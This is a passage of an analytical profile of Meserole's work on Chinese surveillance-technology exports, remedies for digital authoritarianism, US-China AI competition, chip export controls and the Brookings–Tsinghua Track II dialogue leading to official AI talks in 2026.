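### Do the tools make governments more repressive?

In 2020 Greitens described rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent". She found little correlation between how democratic a country was and whether it adopted a Chinese platform. France and Germany had platform projects, as did Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia.

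Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman later studied international trade in facial recognition technology in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same pattern in imports from the United States. Imports from China also coincided with a decline in the quality of the importing country's political institutions.

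These results seem to conflict with Greitens's, but she counted complete policing platforms while the economists counted trade in facial recognition. A city government may buy a policing platform to answer emergency calls faster, while facial recognition has an obvious use for a government that fears protesters.

The study is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the technology caused the decline. A government under pressure from protests may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, and it might have done just as much damage without the cameras. Weiss raised this problem in 2020. She argued that to measure the effect, researchers need to know how the countries that bought the tools differed from those that considered them and declined, and to estimate what the buyers would have done without them.

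Two examples from Peterson and Hoffman suggest that the way surveillance technology is used depends heavily on the buyer's laws. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition. French law bans real-time facial recognition, so the city does not use all their features. Myanmar's capital bought 335 cameras from Huawei, and when the army returned to power it removed the legal protections against surveillance without a warrant. The new rulers could then use a system that was already there, though the cameras did not cause the change of government.

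### Meserole's answer: normalisation

Meserole partly answered the question in his 2022 testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. He began with Iran, where most of the evidence does point to China. After the 2009 protests, Iran bought a system from the Chinese company ZTE that could monitor phone calls and nearly all internet traffic. It later bought video surveillance from another Chinese company, Tiandy. In 2022 its parliament advanced an internet bill modelled partly on China's approach, and one lawmaker praised China's "unique and innovative experience in this field".

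Saudi Arabia was a harder case because its government had spied on dissidents with Israeli technology, and a royal adviser had used Twitter, an American platform, to collect names of people to target. Meserole argued that China had still contributed, because its example had helped make such repression seem normal. As evidence, he cited Saudi officials who said that they had studied China's use of technology and that there was "a lot to learn" from it.

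This argument explains how China could have influence without selling anything, but it is hard to test. The Saudi remark shows interest in China's technology, but it doesn't show that the government would have spied on fewer people without China's example. Democracies also influence what seems normal. Weiss argues that when they allow intrusive surveillance at home, other governments face weaker international consequences for adopting it.

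The committee's co-chair, James McGovern, asked Meserole whether policy should focus on particular countries or on the technologies and how governments used them. Meserole replied that someone suffering repression would probably not care who had supplied the tools. He said the supplier still mattered to Washington because the United States had more leverage over some governments than others.

### Remedies

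Besides export controls, Polyakova and Meserole proposed four remedies in 2019:

- **Sanctions.** The United States would officially label governments "digital authoritarian" if they regularly used mass surveillance without adequate safeguards. It would heavily sanction the companies that supplied them, including American and European ones.
- **A democratic model.** Western governments and companies would develop surveillance that improved security while protecting civil liberties, and that could compete with China's on cost.
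- **A code of conduct.** Democracies, technology companies and civil society would agree on how to deal with social media manipulation, on common terms of use for platforms, and on rules for personal data.
- **Public education.** Governments would teach young people to judge online information critically.

The proposal to sanction Western suppliers too is a strength because many countries sell these tools. But it does not define adequate safeguards, and Washington might hesitate to apply the label to a partner such as Saudi Arabia. The code and the education programmes mainly address disinformation and the misuse of data, so they would do little to stop a city from buying a police platform.

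The democratic model responds most directly to local demand, but the 2019 paper did not describe a product that a mayor could buy instead of a Chinese system. Greitens thought China's ready-made systems might appeal more to local politicians because they were quicker to set up, and elections leave little time to show results.

By 2022 Meserole was more concerned with how the US government organised its response. He told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that Washington reacted case by case to actions by China or Iran, and called for "a single coherent policy". He was especially worried about the five billion people outside China, the United States and Europe, whose countries were still building their digital infrastructure. He recommended a temporary bipartisan commission, a review of how government offices worked together, and more support for privacy tools such as VPNs and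 encrypted group video.

He also wanted a government office to regularly publish information on how states used surveillance and censorship. This may be his most useful proposal, because researchers still lack consistent data on what governments buy and how they use it.

Greitens had warned against giving every country the same message about the dangers of Chinese technology. The two positions are compatible if the United States applies the same standards everywhere but explains them differently to a mayor worried about murders than to a defence minister worried about spying.

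### What governments did

By mid-2022 the United States had acted mainly against Chinese companies. It had restricted exports to some of them, blocked certain imports and banned Americans from investing in listed firms. It was also working on the problem with the European Union and seven other governments. In 2020 the State Department had published voluntary advice for companies that exported surveillance technology.

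Peterson and Hoffman could not tell how well these measures were working because supply chains were opaque. Thousands of Chinese surveillance companies were not on the US export blacklist. One of the investment bans named a SenseTime subsidiary but not the parent company.

Democracies had done less to offer an alternative. At the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body that sets technical standards, Chinese companies were the only ones proposing standards for facial recognition. Many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East adopted them. Taking part can cost a company $300,000 a year for each engineer, so Peterson and Hoffman recommended subsidies. They also urged Congress to require warrants for police facial recognition searches, since the United States would struggle to promote a democratic model it did not follow.

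Meserole was optimistic about the restrictions, writing in his 2022 testimony that the era in which Chinese firms could easily and openly develop and export repressive technology was "drawing to a close". Hikvision and Dahua's 34% share of the camera market, reported in 2025, suggests that his optimism was premature, although it does not show how many of those cameras went to repressive governments.

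## How did he think the United States and China should manage AI competition?

In 2018, Meserole proposed that the United States and China make war less likely by continuing to trade in most AI products, restricting the hardware needed to build the most powerful systems, and telling each other more about what they were doing. He later recommended tighter hardware controls on human rights grounds, and he helped start an unofficial dialogue on military AI between American and Chinese experts.

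### The security dilemma

A country that is unsure of a rival's intentions and strength may build up its own forces as a precaution. The rival sees this as aggression and does the same. Both become less safe, and they can end up in a war that neither wanted. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that new military technology makes the problem worse by adding uncertainty about how it will be used and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but they did not know how armies would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other would develop more powerful nuclear missiles.

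AI creates both kinds of uncertainty. Militaries can build it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, and a rival may combine these in ways nobody expects. It is also unclear how powerful AI will become. Meserole thought steady improvements in algorithms, data and computing power made progress fairly predictable in the short run but not in the long run.

He suggested that each military run war games and show its new tactics in public to reduce uncertainty about how it would use AI. He gave the example of a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones. A display like that shows rivals what to expect, but it can also alarm them.

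Uncertainty about AI's future power was harder to deal with, because companies develop most AI commercially and depend on a global supply chain. Meserole saw three options:

- **Full cooperation:** open trade in commercial AI, with joint bodies to monitor its military uses. He thought neither country trusted the other enough to accept the dependence this would bring.
- **Full competition:** strict export controls on AI hardware and software. This would be extremely expensive, and each country would know less about what the other could do.
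- **Partial cooperation and competition:** controls on selected technologies, with official channels for sharing information about them.

He chose the third as the "least worst option". Open markets give each government some idea of what the other country can build. Export controls remove part of that information, and the official channels were meant to replace it.

Meserole worried that governments would decide case by case what to restrict, so he suggested a general rule of fairly free trade in AI applications and strict controls on the hardware needed to produce them.

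The rule had a gap, because free trade in applications would include facial recognition software for police. Within a year, he and Polyakova were calling for sanctions on companies that supplied such tools to repressive governments.

### Is it an arms race?

Meserole wrote that a limited AI arms race was far better than an all-out one. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry makes two or more countries' military spending grow abnormally fast. Spending normally grows 4–5% a year, but in an arms race it grows more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology,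 more like electricity than a missile.

Meserole's argument requires only that each government reacts to what it fears the other's AI might do, whether or not the competition is called an arms race. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better. When an audience member asked in January 2025 whether the two countries were destined for an arms race, Meserole said it depended on the definition. He thought it mattered more whether each side understood what the other was trying to achieve.

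The term may still do harm, because officials who believe they are in a race may skip safety tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that a country is sometimes right to arm even if its rival will respond. This argument is more difficult for Meserole because he rejected full competition for its cost and the uncertainty it would create, without comparing these with the possible benefits of a lasting American lead.

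### From stability to human rights

Meserole's general idea of controlling hardware has held up better than the examples he gave in 2018, which were quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, designed to imitate the brain. The leading AI systems have instead relied on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which his essay mentioned only as the technology then in use.

In 2019 Polyakova and Meserole addressed more ordinary hardware, the chips and sensors in surveillance systems. In July 2020 Meserole told the US Commission on International Religious Freedom that China had not yet shown it could make the photolithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. These machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. He wanted the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan, the two other democracies that made them, to block further sales to China. Without the machines,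 a country that cannot buy chips will find it much harder to make its own.

By September 2022 the US government had restricted sales of Nvidia's GPUs to China. Meserole welcomed this in his testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. He said that China had probably used Nvidia or AMD processors to train its software for identifying religious minorities. The restrictions, he said, would not "cripple" China's ability to develop such software, but would make it harder to do so on a large scale. He wanted "more and more restrictions" on hardware that China could get only from the United States.

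His reason for the controls changed. In 2018 he wanted to limit each country's dependence on the other without making war more likely, while in 2020 and 2022 he wanted to protect people from surveillance. These aims can conflict, because controls that keep tightening may help a persecuted minority but may also convince China that the United States is trying to hold it back. In 2020 he did not discuss how China might respond.

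Chip controls are also an imprecise way to limit surveillance. Training facial recognition software takes far less computing power than training a large language model, so a shortage of advanced chips slows frontier AI more than it slows a police camera network.

### What controls followed

In October 2022, less than a month after that hearing, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. These controls were close to what Meserole had proposed in 2020. Flynn had also examined controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with software and data, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a brief from the research centre CSET.

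Meserole's emphasis on allies was sound. In the 1970s the United States dominated commercial nuclear energy and could by itself keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing certain facilities, according to CNAS (2023). It has no such dominance in chips, whose supply chain runs through many countries.

American chip policy had become inconsistent by late 2026. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences to sell China more than 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*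 (2026). But Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November the department instead tightened its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Partly to stop this, a new rule requires licences to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule also restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens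 AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The United States was therefore approving direct sales to China while making it harder for Chinese customers to rent similar chips elsewhere. Meserole had warned about this kind of case-by-case policy in 2018. His prediction that controls would hamper China without crippling it has held up so far. He estimated that the American lead in AI has narrowed, although he linked that to distillation.

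### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The other half of Meserole's 2018 plan was communication. In October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track II dialogue (regular talks between people outside government) on AI and national security. Brookings had suggested the dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a conference that July. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks, and the teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic.

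Ryan Hass, who moderated the discussion recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), called Meserole "one of the key drivers" of the project. Meserole recalled that AI was improving quickly and that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The two governments had little trust in each other and hardly communicated about AI. He feared that misunderstandings could lead to a conflict neither country wanted.

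He favored starting with only two countries because he thought useful norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between two powers and then spread. He hoped the United States and China could develop norms for AI that would spread in the same way.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, pointed out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have no monopoly on AI, which companies largely developed. It is also hard to check whether a country is keeping its promises. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, wrote in his contribution to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the same AI software can serve military and civilian purposes, and that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Inspecting the software closely enough to be sure could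 expose military secrets.

### Memos, war games and a glossary

The teams kept the early meetings private and published nothing for several years. Before the first rounds, they exchanged memos on how they understood various topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos were on the ways AI can fail. If each side believes that the other does not understand these dangers and will rush ahead without safeguards, it has a reason to do the same. He said the memos helped to answer people who used this argument for deploying military AI before it was ready. His account is a participant's judgement and does not show that either military changed its plans.

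The war games began as simple hypotheticals meant to get participants away from their prepared positions. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, avoided saying which country had made the mistake in a scenario. The topics included accidental use of AI-enabled weapons, disinformation and the use of AI with nuclear forces. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and the differences showed what each feared most.

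In 2018 Meserole recommended war games to help each military anticipate a rival's tactics. When people from both countries played them together, they also had a chance to see how the other side might interpret an accident.

The teams found that they often used the same terms differently, so they began work on a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They published the first version that August, after Meserole had left Brookings. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The nine terms added in 2025 came from a list of 20 terms about AI risk that the teams had discussed in Munich, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*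 (2025).

The Chinese and American teams published separate glossaries, with the Chinese definitions appearing in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Dong Ting, a Chinese participant, said the teams discussed "meaningful human control" to understand why their views differed, rather than just to agree on a definition. The glossaries can therefore help negotiators avoid misunderstandings, but they do not commit either government to anything.

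Politics often slowed the work. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said new American sanctions made the talks harder. This was a problem for Meserole's 2018 plan because he had assumed the two countries could restrict trade while sharing more information.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Early that year, before the two governments held their first official talks on AI in May, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the Track II teams had reached the same view.

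Kahl said that the group was proud of the leaders' decision, while Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, traced the progress to the glossary. But the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks of May 2024. Hass has called those talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The decision may also have originated in 2022, when the United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons, so it was China that took a new position in 2024.

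The Track II talks may have helped by showing that Chinese experts could accept the principle. Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so he was well placed to pass the idea on. But none of this proves that the talks influenced either president. Edelman says governments can deny any connection with what Track II participants agree on. This lets participants speak more freely but also makes their influence very hard to trace.

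The principle is narrow, since it allows AI in early warning systems and other parts of nuclear command. Kahl has proposed adding a promise that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. He also suggested advance notice of exercises that use AI and a shared list of the ways military AI can fail, which would develop the idea behind the early memos.

### Official talks in 2026

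The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after the talks of May 2024. The unofficial dialogue continued, and it had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an official AI dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. The Track II talks had concentrated instead on how the two countries' own militaries used AI.

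The United States and China held the first official session in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

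Bessent said in November that the channel would let either country quickly warn the other about a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). This could reduce the danger, described by Xiao, that one country mistakes the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The channel is also the closest the governments have come to the official channels that Meserole recommended in 2018, although he wanted them to cover the technologies under export controls.

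As of 17 November, the next round was still only expected, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.
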